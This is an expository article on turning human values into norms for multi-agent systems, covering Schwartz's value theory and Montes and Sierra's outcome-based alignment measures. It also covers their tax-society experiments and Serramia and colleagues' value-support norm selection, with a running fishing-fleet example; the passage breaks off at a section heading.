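# Encoding human values as norms in autonomous agents, from Schwartz's theory of basic values

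## Schwartz's values, norms and agent societies

Software agents that share an environment need some way to settle who may do what. One way is to give them norms, which are explicit rules that oblige, permit or forbid actions. Suppose five agents each direct a fishing boat for a different owner. The owners all want the same spot, and the fish stock will shrink if every boat fishes there as hard as it can. The agents could adopt a rule, binding on all five boats, that the first to arrive keeps the spot for the day, that the boats take turns, or that each boat has a daily quota. An owner who prizes success will probably prefer the first rule, at least if his boat is fast. One who cares about equal treatment will lean towards turns, and one who worries about next year's catch will want the quota.

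Research on encoding human values as norms studies how the values of agents' owners become the rules their agents follow. It combines the computer science of agent societies with the psychology of values, for which many designers rely on the work of Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

### What a value is

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, listed five features of values on which earlier writers broadly agreed and which he had built into his theory in 1992. A value is (1) a belief (2) about an end state or way of behaving that a person finds desirable. It (3) applies beyond any particular situation, (4) guides how the person chooses and judges actions, people and events, and (5) ranks higher or lower than the person's other values. Security and independence have all five features, but thirst and a preference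 for blue ties do not. Schwartz (2022) adds a sixth feature that follows from the fifth: the relative importance of all the values relevant to an action guides that action.

The third feature distinguishes values from norms. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport, and among friends or strangers, whereas a norm applies to a particular act in particular circumstances.

These features define what a value is, but not which values there are. Schwartz distinguishes values by the motivational goal each one expresses, and he traces these goals to three requirements that every person and society must meet: people's needs as biological organisms, coordination with one another, and the survival and functioning of groups. He derived conformity, for example, from the second and third requirements, because people cannot interact smoothly or sustain a group unless they restrain impulses that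 would hurt others. Self-direction comes from an organism's need for mastery and the autonomy that interaction requires. In his introduction to the European Social Survey's *The Human Values Scale* (2023), Schwartz also assumes that values evolved so that people could tell each other about their needs and cooperate in meeting them.

People seldom think about those underlying requirements. Montes (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of a shopper asked why she paid for her groceries. She would say it was the right thing to do. Hardly anyone would answer that widespread theft could bring down the social order on which their own survival depends. On this reading, a value is a shortcut that spares people a long calculation.

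Schwartz arrived at ten values. The table lists them with their goals and with the requirements from which he derived each.

| Value | Motivational goal | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Organism, interaction |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Organism |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Organism |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Interaction, group |
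| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Organism, interaction, group |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Interaction, group |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Organism, interaction, group |
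| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Organism, group |

Schwartz thinks that universalism emerges only once people deal with outsiders, see that groups depend on each other and notice that natural resources are scarce. The five boats are in roughly this position. He also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, whose goal is to find meaning in life. He left it out of the ten because he was unsure that it follows from the three requirements, and therefore that every culture recognises it.

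### The circle of values

Acting on one value has consequences for other values. Someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for people who need help, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Accepting inherited customs gets in the way of seeking novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Other values are compatible. Benevolence and conformity, for example, both call for behaviour that one's close group approves of.

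Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. The table above lists them in order around it, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values share a motive. For example, power and achievement both aim at social esteem, and security and power both deal with threats by controlling relationships and resources. The further apart two values are on the circle, the more their motives clash. Tradition and conformity share one wedge because both put others' expectations before the self. Tradition is on the outer edge because it clashes more strongly with the values opposite.

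The circle has two axes. One opposes openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other opposes self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz points out that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts and at different times. Problems arise when a single act or rule has to serve both.

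The circle of values can also be divided by whose interests a value regulates. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction have a personal focus, which means they govern how people express their own interests and characteristics. Benevolence, universalism, tradition, conformity and security have a social focus and govern how people treat others. Security and universalism lie on the boundary because they also regulate how people pursue their own interests. An agent that has to propose rules for a group will need to represent more than its owner's personal-focus values, since half the circle concerns other people.

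The division into ten is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz held from the start that the circle is a continuum, much like a colour wheel, which a later theory might cut up differently. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, did so and arrived at 19 values:

- Self-direction became autonomy of thought and autonomy of action.
- Power became dominance over people and control of resources.
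- Security became personal security and societal security.
- Conformity became compliance with rules and avoidance of upsetting other people.
- Benevolence became caring for members of one's group and being dependable towards them.
- Universalism became concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance.
- Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition each remained a single value.
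- Two values gained a place of their own: face, meaning the protection of one's public image, and humility.

The finer division into 19 values can matter in practice. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security tended to expect harm from immigration, while valuing personal security did not predict that expectation. A single security score would have hidden this difference. In the fishery, the owner who wants a quota to protect the stock and the owner who wants equal turns both score high on universalism, and only the 19-value version separates them. Researchers who do not need the detail can merge neighbouring values back into the ten, or into the four groups at the ends of the axes.

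### How a person's values are measured

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, presents 56 specific values such as "equality" or "pleasure", each with a short gloss. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). To anchor their use of the scale, they first read the list and pick out their most and least important values. Schwartz chose rating over ranking partly because people may consider two values equally important and a ranking cannot show that someone rejects a value. A respondent's score for each of the ten basic values is the average of their ratings of the specific values that belong to it.

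The survey is long and rather abstract, and people with little schooling found it difficult. Schwartz and his collaborators therefore developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people that don't mention values explicitly, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz recommended a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years. He estimated that the 21 items would take five or six minutes.

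In the same paper he warned against items about particular situations. An older, widely used scale sorted people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" partly by whether they chose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. When researchers replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists rose or fell depending on whether inflation or unemployment was the bigger concern at the time. Answers to such items reflect the state of the economy as well as the person's values.

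Raw ratings have a further defect. Some people call nearly everything important, and others keep to the middle of the scale. Suppose that two boat owners both score 5 out of 6 on security. The first averages 5.2 over all 21 items and the second averages 3.8. Security is then slightly below par among the first owner's concerns and well above it among the second's, although the raw scores are the same. GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, recommends a simple correction for the 21-item scale, called centring:

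centred score for a value = average over that value's items − average over all items

After centring, the first owner scores −0.2 for security and the second scores +1.2. Centred scores no longer show whether one person cares more than another about values in general. Schwartz accepts this loss because an act usually serves some values and works against others, so the trade-off between them guides behaviour. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it works against hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. A person's high rating for tradition is therefore of little use for predicting whether she will go unless we also know how she rates the other values.

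An experiment that Schwartz describes in *Basic Human Values* illustrates the trade-off. Ninety participants in Israel filled in the Value Survey and then divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Cooperating meant giving up a little of one's own possible gain so that the partner received the most. Among people who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other three groups, including the group that rated both values high. The groups were small and the result is a correlation, but it gives a designer a reason to store a person's whole value system, meaning her values and their order or weights, and not just a list of the values she endorses.

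### Agents and norms

A multi-agent system consists of several autonomous agents, software or human, that act in a shared environment. Computer scientists often model it as a set of states, where the agents' actions move the system from one state to another. In the fishery, a state includes where each boat is, what it has caught, how much money its owner has and how many fish remain.

One common design is the BDI agent, named for the beliefs, desires and intentions that its programmer represents explicitly. Beliefs describe the world, for example that the spot is free or the fuel is low, and the agent updates them as it perceives things. Desires are states it would like to bring about, such as a full hold. The programmer also supplies a library of plans, each with the conditions under which it applies. The agent commits to a plan that suits its current beliefs and goals, and this commitment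 is an intention. If it then finds another boat on the spot, it revises the belief, drops the plan and looks for a different one. No part of this loop represents benevolence or security, so a designer who wants to include them has to decide whether to add them as goals, as a way of ranking plans, or in some other form.

Montes distinguishes two uses of "norm" in this field. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads from agent to agent, for example by imitation, until most of them follow it. If each skipper copies the others in keeping a certain distance, the fleet has a convention that nobody decided on and that exists only inside the agents. A prescription is an explicit obligation, permission or prohibition. It is usually recorded outside the agents, where they can consult it and reason about it, and a central authority or mechanism typically designs and enforces it. Montes reserves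 the unqualified word "norm" for prescriptions.

A norm in this sense often has three parts. The condition states when the norm applies and to whom. The deontic operator marks it as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. The target is the action or state of affairs the norm is about. "If another boat already occupies the spot, it is forbidden to cast nets there" has all three, and so does "if a boat lands more than its quota, its owner is obliged to hand over the surplus". The normative system is the set of all norms in force.

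Stating a norm does not ensure that agents follow it, so designers also need a way to enforce it. One way is regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible. For example, the software that runs the fishery rejects a command to cast nets at an occupied spot. In the model of states and transitions, that transition disappears. Where the designer cannot control the environment so completely, a norm needs sanctions, such as a fine for a detected violation, or rewards for compliance. The forbidden transition then remains, but it leads to a state in which the offender is poorer. Sanctions usually require a further norm that obliges some agent to collect the fine, although designers sometimes leave that job to the platform on which the agents run. A system can combine both methods, but only sanctions let an agent weigh the penalty against its reasons for breaking the rule.

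### From values to norms

The owners' values still have to be translated into norms for the fishery. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in a paper also titled *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, place values in individual agents and norms at the level of the whole system. Values are also abstract, while norms deal with concrete actions and states. Before a value can be related to a norm, someone has to ground it, which means giving it a concrete, checkable meaning in a specific context. In Montes and colleagues' example, gender equality might mean equal pay and promotion prospects for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home. Schwartz carefully removed context from his questionnaires so that the answers would hold across situations. An agent's designer has to put the context back, because a score on a 21-item scale doesn't determine whether equality in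 a fishery means equal time at the good spot or equal catches.

Two owners who rank equality first may still want different rules because they interpret equality differently. The disagreement is harder to resolve when owners rank their values differently, and the norm will also bind the owners who lose out. Schwartz allows that groups and countries have their own value hierarchies, but a hierarchy for the whole fleet would not settle which owner should give way.

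Researchers disagree about where values should enter an agent society. Montes and colleagues would judge a norm by its outcomes, so the turn-taking rule counts as fair if the states it leads to score well on a grounded version of fairness. In another approach, the designer first states which values each norm promotes or demotes, and the system selects norms on that basis. Others have each agent use values to choose between plans and decide whether to comply with a norm. A fourth view is that agents should learn values from what humans do, say or prefer, rather than have people write them in by hand.

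## The view that norms are judged by their outcomes

Montes holds that a norm is moral only to the extent that its effects agree with the values of interest. She contrasts this with deontological ethics, which allows that a rule can be right or wrong whatever its results. In the fishery, for example, one can test whether turn-taking promotes equality by letting the boats take turns for a season and then looking at the owners' incomes. The rule is aligned with equality if the incomes have moved closer together, but not if they have moved apart, even if the rule seemed fair when it was proposed.

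The view comes mainly from researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona. The designer first translates a value into a goal, such as a narrow spread of incomes. A norm makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely or impossible. The norm is aligned with the value to the degree that the outcomes it makes likely satisfy the goal.

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) build on goals because anyone can check a goal against the state of the system, which is not true of an abstract value, and because the designer keeps full control over what the value means. The needs from which Schwartz derived his values, such as biological survival, hardly apply to software. They build on norms because the host of a platform often cannot see inside agents that other people have built, let alone reprogram them,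 but can set the platform's rules. Montes and Sierra also object to systems that take as input a designer's statement of which values each norm supports, because they think that support should be measured.

### Preferences between states

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, define alignment using the usual model of states and transitions, in which a norm can change which state an action leads to. For example, without taxes, payday takes a person from x euros to x plus her salary. A 20% income tax replaces that transition with one to x plus 80% of her salary.

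A value, for a given agent, is then a preference over pairs of states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s as far as that value is concerned. The alignment of a norm is the average of these numbers over every path, or sequence of transitions, that is possible once the norm is in force:

alignment = sum of Prf(state before, state after) over all transitions on all paths ÷ total number of those transitions

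A positive result means the norm tends to move the world towards states the agent prefers. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's gives their relative alignment. The number of paths is usually enormous, so Sierra and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo sampling, which simulates a random selection of fixed-length paths and averages over them.

They tried the definition on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other earns nothing. The researchers compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from winnings of 6, 5 from winnings of 9, and nothing from smaller sums. In the simplest of their four readings of equality, a transition is good if it shrinks the gap between the players' total winnings,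 measured as a fraction of the richer player's total.

Suppose both players cooperate in the first round and only one of them does in the second. Without a tax, their totals go from 6 and 6 to 6 and 15. The relative gap rises from 0 to 9/15, so the preference for that transition is −0.6. Under the flat tax, the totals go from 4 and 4 to 4 and 10, which again gives −0.6 because the tax reduces all winnings in proportion. The incremental tax leads to totals of 3 and 7 and a slightly higher preference of −0.57. In samples of 20,000 ten-round games, the incremental tax was the best aligned with this reading of equality whenever one player always chose the same action and the other chose at random. When both chose at random, their winnings evened out under every norm, so no norm was better aligned than the others.

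In this example, the average depends only on a game's first and last states. Each round's preference is the old gap minus the new one, so adding up ten rounds cancels the gaps in between. With other preference functions, the states in between also affect the average. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) scores each transition by how equal the players are after it. A game with long stretches of inequality then gets a lower average than one without them, even if both end in the same state.

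The definition also gives every transition the same weight, as though all were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, because both the norms and the agents' choices make some transitions more likely than others. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) keeps the assumption for simplicity.

### Scoring the final state

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) changed the definition in two ways. They scored only the final state of a simulated run, as a policy-maker with a long-term target might. They also gave that state a single score for the whole society, from the standpoint of an outside examiner such as a tax authority, whereas Sierra and colleagues had given each agent its own preferences. Montes and Sierra regard the second change as the bigger departure because it makes values a standard for judging the system rather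 than something individuals hold.

Their 2022 paper puts this into general form. The designer supplies a semantics function for each value, which grounds the value by giving every state a score from −1 (the state strongly opposes the value) to +1 (it strongly promotes it). The alignment of a normative system N with a value v is the score one should expect at the end of a run:

Algn(N, v) = expected value of f(final state) when N is in force, where f is the semantics function of v

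For equality of wealth or income, they build f from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. To compute it, one adds up the differences between all ordered pairs of people and divides by twice the squared number of people times the average. If two boat owners earn 3 and 1, the differences add up to 2 + 2 = 4, the divisor is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, and the index is 0.25. The semantics function is

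f(state) = 1 − 2 × Gini index

so this state scores +0.5.

With only two people, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, so under this formula even a state in which one person takes everything scores 0, which is supposed to mean neutral. Montes and Sierra had therefore used 1 − 4 × Gini in their 2020 paper on two-player games. On that scale, incomes of 3 and 1 score 0 instead of +0.5. Both formulas rank states in the same order, but they set the boundary between approval and disapproval at different points, so the designer has to choose between them.

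Suppose that turn-taking leads to incomes of 2 and 2 in 80% of runs and 3 and 1 in the rest. On the 1 − 2 × Gini scale, its alignment is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.9. If a first-come rule leads to 3 and 1 half the time and 4 and 0 the other half, its alignment is +0.25. The relative alignment of turn-taking with respect to the first-come rule is then +0.65.

Once alignment is a number, a computer can look for the normative system that makes it as large as possible:

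N* = argmax Algn(N, V)

Here V is the set of values of interest, and the search covers every normative system the designer allows. In Montes and Sierra's method, these systems share the same norms and differ only in their parameters, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine. The search can therefore adjust a norm the designer has supplied, such as a quota, but cannot introduce a new one.

The method can't be used until someone has written the semantics functions. Montes and Sierra hope that later systems will derive these functions automatically from an abstract value and a description of the setting. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) say that the field still had no foundational computational model of values and propose one that builds on social psychology.

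### A simulated tax society

Montes and Sierra tested their method on a simulated society of 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the simulation ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the simulation pays all of it back out. Ten agents are evaders who always try to avoid the tax, while the other 190 always pay. No agent reasons about the norms or changes its behaviour in response to them.

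Four norms govern each round:

- The tax norm sets the fraction of their wealth that members of each group must pay.
- The redistribution norm sets the share of the fund that each group receives and divides equally among its members.
- The detection norm sets the probability of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50% because enforcement is difficult.
- The fine norm sets the additional fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax.

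That makes twelve parameters, five each for taxes and redistribution and one each for detection and fines. The two values are equality, measured by the semantics function above, and fairness, which Montes and Sierra define as the punishment of evaders. A state's fairness score is twice the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group, minus 1. The score is +1 if all ten evaders are in that group and −1 if none are.

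They also wanted norms that promote both values together, so they multiplied a state's two scores. When both scores were negative, they made the result negative too, so that two failures would not count as a success. This standard is demanding, since scores of +0.7 on both values give a combined score of only +0.49.

Montes and Sierra searched for good parameters with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 normative systems with random parameters. For each system, the computer simulates 500 runs of ten rounds and averages the scores of the final states. The algorithm then draws two systems at random and keeps the better one as a parent. It chooses a second parent in the same way and mixes the parents' parameters to produce offspring. The five best systems of each generation survive unchanged. The search ends when a system scores above 0.9, after 50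 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total. Nobody has a formula for how alignment depends on the tax rates, and the method doesn't need one. But scoring 100 systems takes half a million simulated rounds, and Montes and Sierra expect the amount of computation to grow with the size of the society. "Optimal" in their results means the best system the search found before it stopped.

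In the table of results, the first column of figures is a baseline in which nobody pays anything and wealth doesn't change. The last column is a system that Montes and Sierra searched for separately, by maximising the lower of the two alignments.

| | Baseline | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Combined norms | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
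| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader (%) | 0 | 44 | 45 | 31 | 45 |
| Fine (%) | 0 | 61 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alignment with equality | +0.34 | +0.95 | +0.60 | +0.71 | +0.74 |
| Alignment with fairness | −0.59 | −0.28 | +0.93 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
| Combined alignment | −0.22 | −0.26 | +0.56 | +0.66 | +0.56 |

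An alignment of +0.95 with equality corresponds to a Gini index of about 0.03, down from 0.33 at the start. Under the norms that achieve this, everyone pays a broadly similar rate and gets back a broadly similar sum. If the rate were exactly 27% for all and the shares exactly equal, each round would leave 73% of the gap in wealth between any two taxpayers, and ten rounds would leave about 4% of the original gap.

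The fairness norms have an alignment of +0.93, which means that about 96% of the evaders end up in the poorest group, even though the fine and the chance of detection are at most a few points higher than under the equality norms. Montes and Sierra's explanation is that evaders who escape detection rise into the two richest groups, where the tax rates are 72% and 66%. The largest share of this tax revenue goes to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest agents. Very little money flows into or out of the poorest group, so evaders who land there stay there.

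### How much each norm contributes

A designer may want to know which norms are responsible for these twelve numbers. To find out, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants and is unrelated to values in Schwartz's sense. One imagines adding the norms to the system one at a time, notes how much a given norm raises or lowers the alignment when it is added, and averages that change over all possible orders.

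Suppose that a fishing quota without a fine raises alignment by 0.1, a fine without a quota has no effect, and the two together raise it by 0.5. If the quota comes first it adds 0.1, and if it comes second it adds 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The fine adds 0.4 or nothing, which averages to 0.2. The two Shapley values sum to the total gain of 0.5. For a system N with |N| norms, the general formula is

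φ(n) = sum over all sets S of norms without n of [|S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |N|!] × [Algn(S with n) − Algn(S)]

where |S| is the number of norms in S and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the norms in S come before n.

Removing a norm from the tax society is not straightforward, since the model must still specify how money is distributed. Montes and Sierra therefore replace the norm's parameters with those of the baseline, so removing the tax norm sets the tax to zero, and removing the redistribution norm gives all five groups equal shares. The Shapley values of the four norms are as follows.

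| Norm | Equality norms | Fairness norms | Combined norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The equality column adds up to 0.61, the gain from the baseline's +0.34 to +0.95. Taxes account for most of it and redistribution for almost none, so Montes and Sierra infer that wealth already evens out when the agents pay their taxes. That inference looks doubtful, because a tax that takes the same percentage from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the rates here are close to uniform. The gap closes because the fund is paid back in roughly equal shares, but the baseline also prescribes equal shares. Since a Shapley value depends on what the designer counts as the absence of a norm, redistribution's 0.03 measures only the benefit of departing slightly from equal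 shares.

The zero for taxes in the last column should also be read with caution, because taxes may well matter a great deal to the combined result. A norm has a Shapley value of zero if it never makes any difference, but also if it helps in some combinations and does equal harm in others. Montes and Sierra show that a zero proves a norm irrelevant only if adding a norm to any combination of the others never lowers the alignment. They checked all the combinations and found that this holds for the equality norms but not for the fairness or combined norms.

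### When values pull apart

Schwartz's circle suggests that a rule designed for one value will often work against another. To measure this, Montes and Sierra define a set of values as compatible to degree d under a normative system if the system's alignment with each value is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the equality norms, but to degree +0.60 under the fairness norms. The fairness norms, which were designed to punish evaders, therefore do fairly well on equality too, while the equality norms do poorly on fairness.

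Norms can have a negative alignment and still improve on the baseline. At the baseline, about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest group, as one would expect by chance. Under the equality norms, 36% are. The score is still below zero because Montes and Sierra set the neutral point at one half.

The combined norms raise the compatibility to +0.71, and the system with the highest minimum reaches +0.74 on both values. That system imposes the highest fine, 85%, but scores lower on fairness than the combined norms. Montes and Sierra take this as further evidence that detection and fines alone do not determine how evaders fare.

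Multiplying scores or maximising the lower one builds a particular compromise into the search. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, leave the compromise until after the search. Their model, NOVA, treats each value as a separate objective. One normative system dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The search returns a set of systems that are not dominated by any other system it found, and the agents then vote on them.

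Riad and colleagues used the same tax society, with a random number of evaders, and compared four search algorithms. NSGA-II did best with two values, though two others statistically tied with it on one of the two quality measures. MOEA/DD did best overall with five values. The system that won the vote scored +0.86 for equality and +0.80 for fairness. Riad and colleagues compare this with Montes and Sierra's two single-value systems from 2021. The joint searches of 2022 are a better benchmark. Their highest-minimum system reached +0.74 on both values, and both of NOVA's scores are higher.

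The winning system's parameters make it hard to credit the search method for this result. The system catches evaders 92% of the time, although Riad and colleagues state the same 50% limit on this rate as Montes and Sierra. Its five redistribution shares add up to 276%, when they should total 100%. The program may rescale the shares, but the 92% detection rate would still be an advantage over the earlier work.

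Their second experiment gives different groups different values. The government wants equality, the middle group wants fairness, the richest wants as large a share of total wealth as possible, the second richest wants the largest gains from the fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate for itself. The remaining group has no values. In an earlier version of the paper, Riad and colleagues show how much these aims conflict. The system best for the richest group gives it 99.9% of all wealth, taxes the poorest group at 98%, and scores −0.60 on equality. The system best for equality leaves the richest group with 20% of the wealth, exactly its share of the population.

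The system that won the vote scores +0.76 for equality and +0.80 for fairness, but it taxes the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate of any group. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of serving every group's values, but the voting procedure may explain it. Each agent has one vote and receives random weights for the norm parameters, for example 0.8 for one and the remaining 0.2 spread over the rest. It votes for the system with the highest weighted total. The weights are unrelated to the agent's values, so members of the poorest group can't use their votes to ask for a lower tax.

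### Averages and risk

Alignment in Montes and Sierra's sense is an expected value, and two rules can have the same expected value but different risks. Suppose a strict quota always leads to a state that scores +0.4 for the security of the fishing community. A looser rule has a 70% chance of leading to a state that scores +1 and a 30% chance of leading to one that scores −1 because the fish stock collapses. Its alignment is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1), which is also +0.4, so a search for the highest alignment ranks the two rules equally.

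The researchers recognise that other weightings are possible. Sierra and colleagues mention accounting for the variance of the preferences, or giving more weight to likelier transitions or to important states, such as those in the distant future. In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra suggest checking whether preferences stay stable along a path, and they note that other fields discount the distant future rather than favour it. Their 2022 paper adds the option of scoring every state that a run visits and taking the average or the minimum. They leave all of these options for others to explore.

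Taking the minimum would detect a rule that ruins the fishery for three years before it recovers. It would not separate the quota from the gamble, because the definition would still average over runs, and 70% of the gamble's runs go well. The system with the highest minimum in the tax society does not help either, because it protects the value that does worst on average, not the people who live through the worst run. A designer would have to change how the definition averages over runs, for example by subtracting half the standard deviation from each rule's average. The quota would then stay at +0.4, and the gamble would fall to about −0.06.

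Montes and colleagues (2023) give each value-based goal a satisfaction threshold, which the agent tries to reach rather than maximizing satisfaction. A high threshold represents a value that the agent cares about deeply. They introduce thresholds for another purpose, but thresholds could be an alternative here. If the threshold for security is +0.3, the quota meets it every time and the looser rule meets it only 70% of the time.

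A defender of the original definition could answer that the tie is harmless if the scores are right. In decision theory, one can score outcomes by asking which gambles a person would accept in exchange for a sure thing. If the community is indifferent between the quota and the gamble, the two should have equal alignment, and if it prefers the quota, the sure outcome should score above +0.4. But the semantics functions in this research do not come from such questions. Montes and Sierra rescale an indicator such as the Gini index to the range from −1 to +1, which does not ensure that an average of the results reflects anyone's attitude to risk.

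### Good results and wronged people

A rule can also score well and still wrong someone, and the tax society contains mild cases of this. The fairness norms score +0.93, yet many honest agents end up in the lower half of the wealth range because the norms take money from honest agents as well as evaders in the rich groups. These losses do not affect the fairness score, which depends only on where the evaders end up. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot for the equality norms, most evaders finish as the richest members of society.

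Montes and Sierra noticed both effects and intend their tools to help address them. A designer who finds the Shapley values or the compatibility unacceptable can revise the norms or the semantics functions and search again. This works if the harm produces a low score on another value the designer has already included. Adding equality to fairness produced norms that were less harsh on honest agents.

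Judging norms by their outcomes works less well when the complaint is about what was done to someone rather than the result. Suppose the fleet adopts a norm that requires the newest of its five owners to hand over his boat. The fish stock recovers, the other four owners earn equal incomes, and a generous pension leaves the fifth no poorer than they are. The final state may score near +1 for both equality and the protection of nature, but the fifth owner can still object that nobody had the right to take his boat.

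Montes and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that Schwartz's theory is neutral between utilitarian and deontological ethics, because people use values to judge actions as well as outcomes. A value-based goal could therefore evaluate a norm by the actions it prescribes or forbids. However, their paper also calls the relation between norms and values consequential, and its alignment formula cannot evaluate actions directly, because the semantics function takes only a state as input. A designer can work around this by recording actions in the state, for instance by adding a count of confiscated boats and lowering the score for each one. But she has to anticipate confiscation, and every other wrong that a high-scoring norm might involve, before she runs the search.

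## The view that norms carry values stated by the designer

Someone who wants to stop the fleet from confiscating a boat could object to the norm itself, without waiting to see its results. She would record that requiring an owner to hand over his boat works against security, and whoever chooses the norms would have to take that into account. Marc Serramia, Maite Lopez-Sanchez, Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar and their collaborators have built several methods on such statements. Some of these researchers work at the same institute near Barcelona as Montes and Sierra.

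In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) take the standpoint of a policymaker who must decide which norms from a list of candidates to enact together. They have in mind cases like Parlement et Citoyens, a website through which French citizens take part in lawmaking. By November 2017 its 11 consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles. An official can say which values each article would serve, even though nobody can simulate France under every combination of them.

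### From ranked values to a set of norms

The policymaker first ranks the values, though she may leave some pairs unranked. She then fills in a value support function, a table that gives each norm a number for each value, from −1 (the norm totally demotes the value) to +1 (it totally promotes it), with 0 meaning that the two are unrelated. For example, a norm that mourners wear dark clothes promotes respect. The table scores the norms themselves, unlike Montes and Sierra's semantics functions, which score states.

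The designer also specifies how the norms relate to each other. Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible, and substitutable if either could replace the other. One norm generalises another if it covers all the same cases and more. For example, a norm requiring a form from all passengers generalises one requiring a form from visitors. A set of norms is sound if it contains no conflicts or redundancy.

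The computer turns the ranking into utilities:

utility of a value = ε + sum of the utilities of the values immediately below it

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each value so that ties are unlikely. When the researchers restated the rule in 2020, they simply used 1, which gives three values in strict order the utilities 3, 2 and 1. The utilities then pass from values to norms:

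utility of a norm = sum over all values of (support for the value × utility of the value)

The value support of a set is the sum of its norms' utilities.

Choosing the set is an optimisation problem with one variable per norm, x, which is 1 if the policymaker enacts the norm and 0 if she does not. For two exclusive norms the program requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so that it can select at most one of them. The same constraint applies to substitutable norms, and to a norm and anything that generalises it. The program also may not select every special case of a general norm at once, since the general norm would say the same thing more briefly. Finally, the total cost must stay within a budget. Among the sets that satisfy all this, the solver maximises

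w₁ × representation + w₂ × unspent share of the budget + w₃ × value support

where the weights add up to 1 and representation measures how much of the candidate list the chosen norms cover. The policymaker sets the weights, so she decides how much money or coverage she would give up for a better fit with the values.

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with border control at an airport, and the example shows how much the result depends on the input. One norm lets all passengers cross freely. The others require passengers to register their passports or fill in a form, with separate form norms for all passengers, for locals and for visitors. Free movement ranks above safety. The paper gives two equally good solutions. Both let everyone cross freely, but one makes the locals fill in a form and the other makes the visitors do so. This odd policy counts as sound only because the researchers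 listed a conflict between free crossing and the form for all passengers, but none between free crossing and the two narrower form norms. In 2020 they listed those conflicts as well.

The arithmetic doesn't support the published solution either. With utilities of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1, because it promotes the first value and demotes the second. A form for locals does the reverse and scores 1 − 2 = −1. Free crossing alone therefore scores higher than the combination, which scores 0. The published solution follows only if one ignores demotion.

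### Four norms for the fishery

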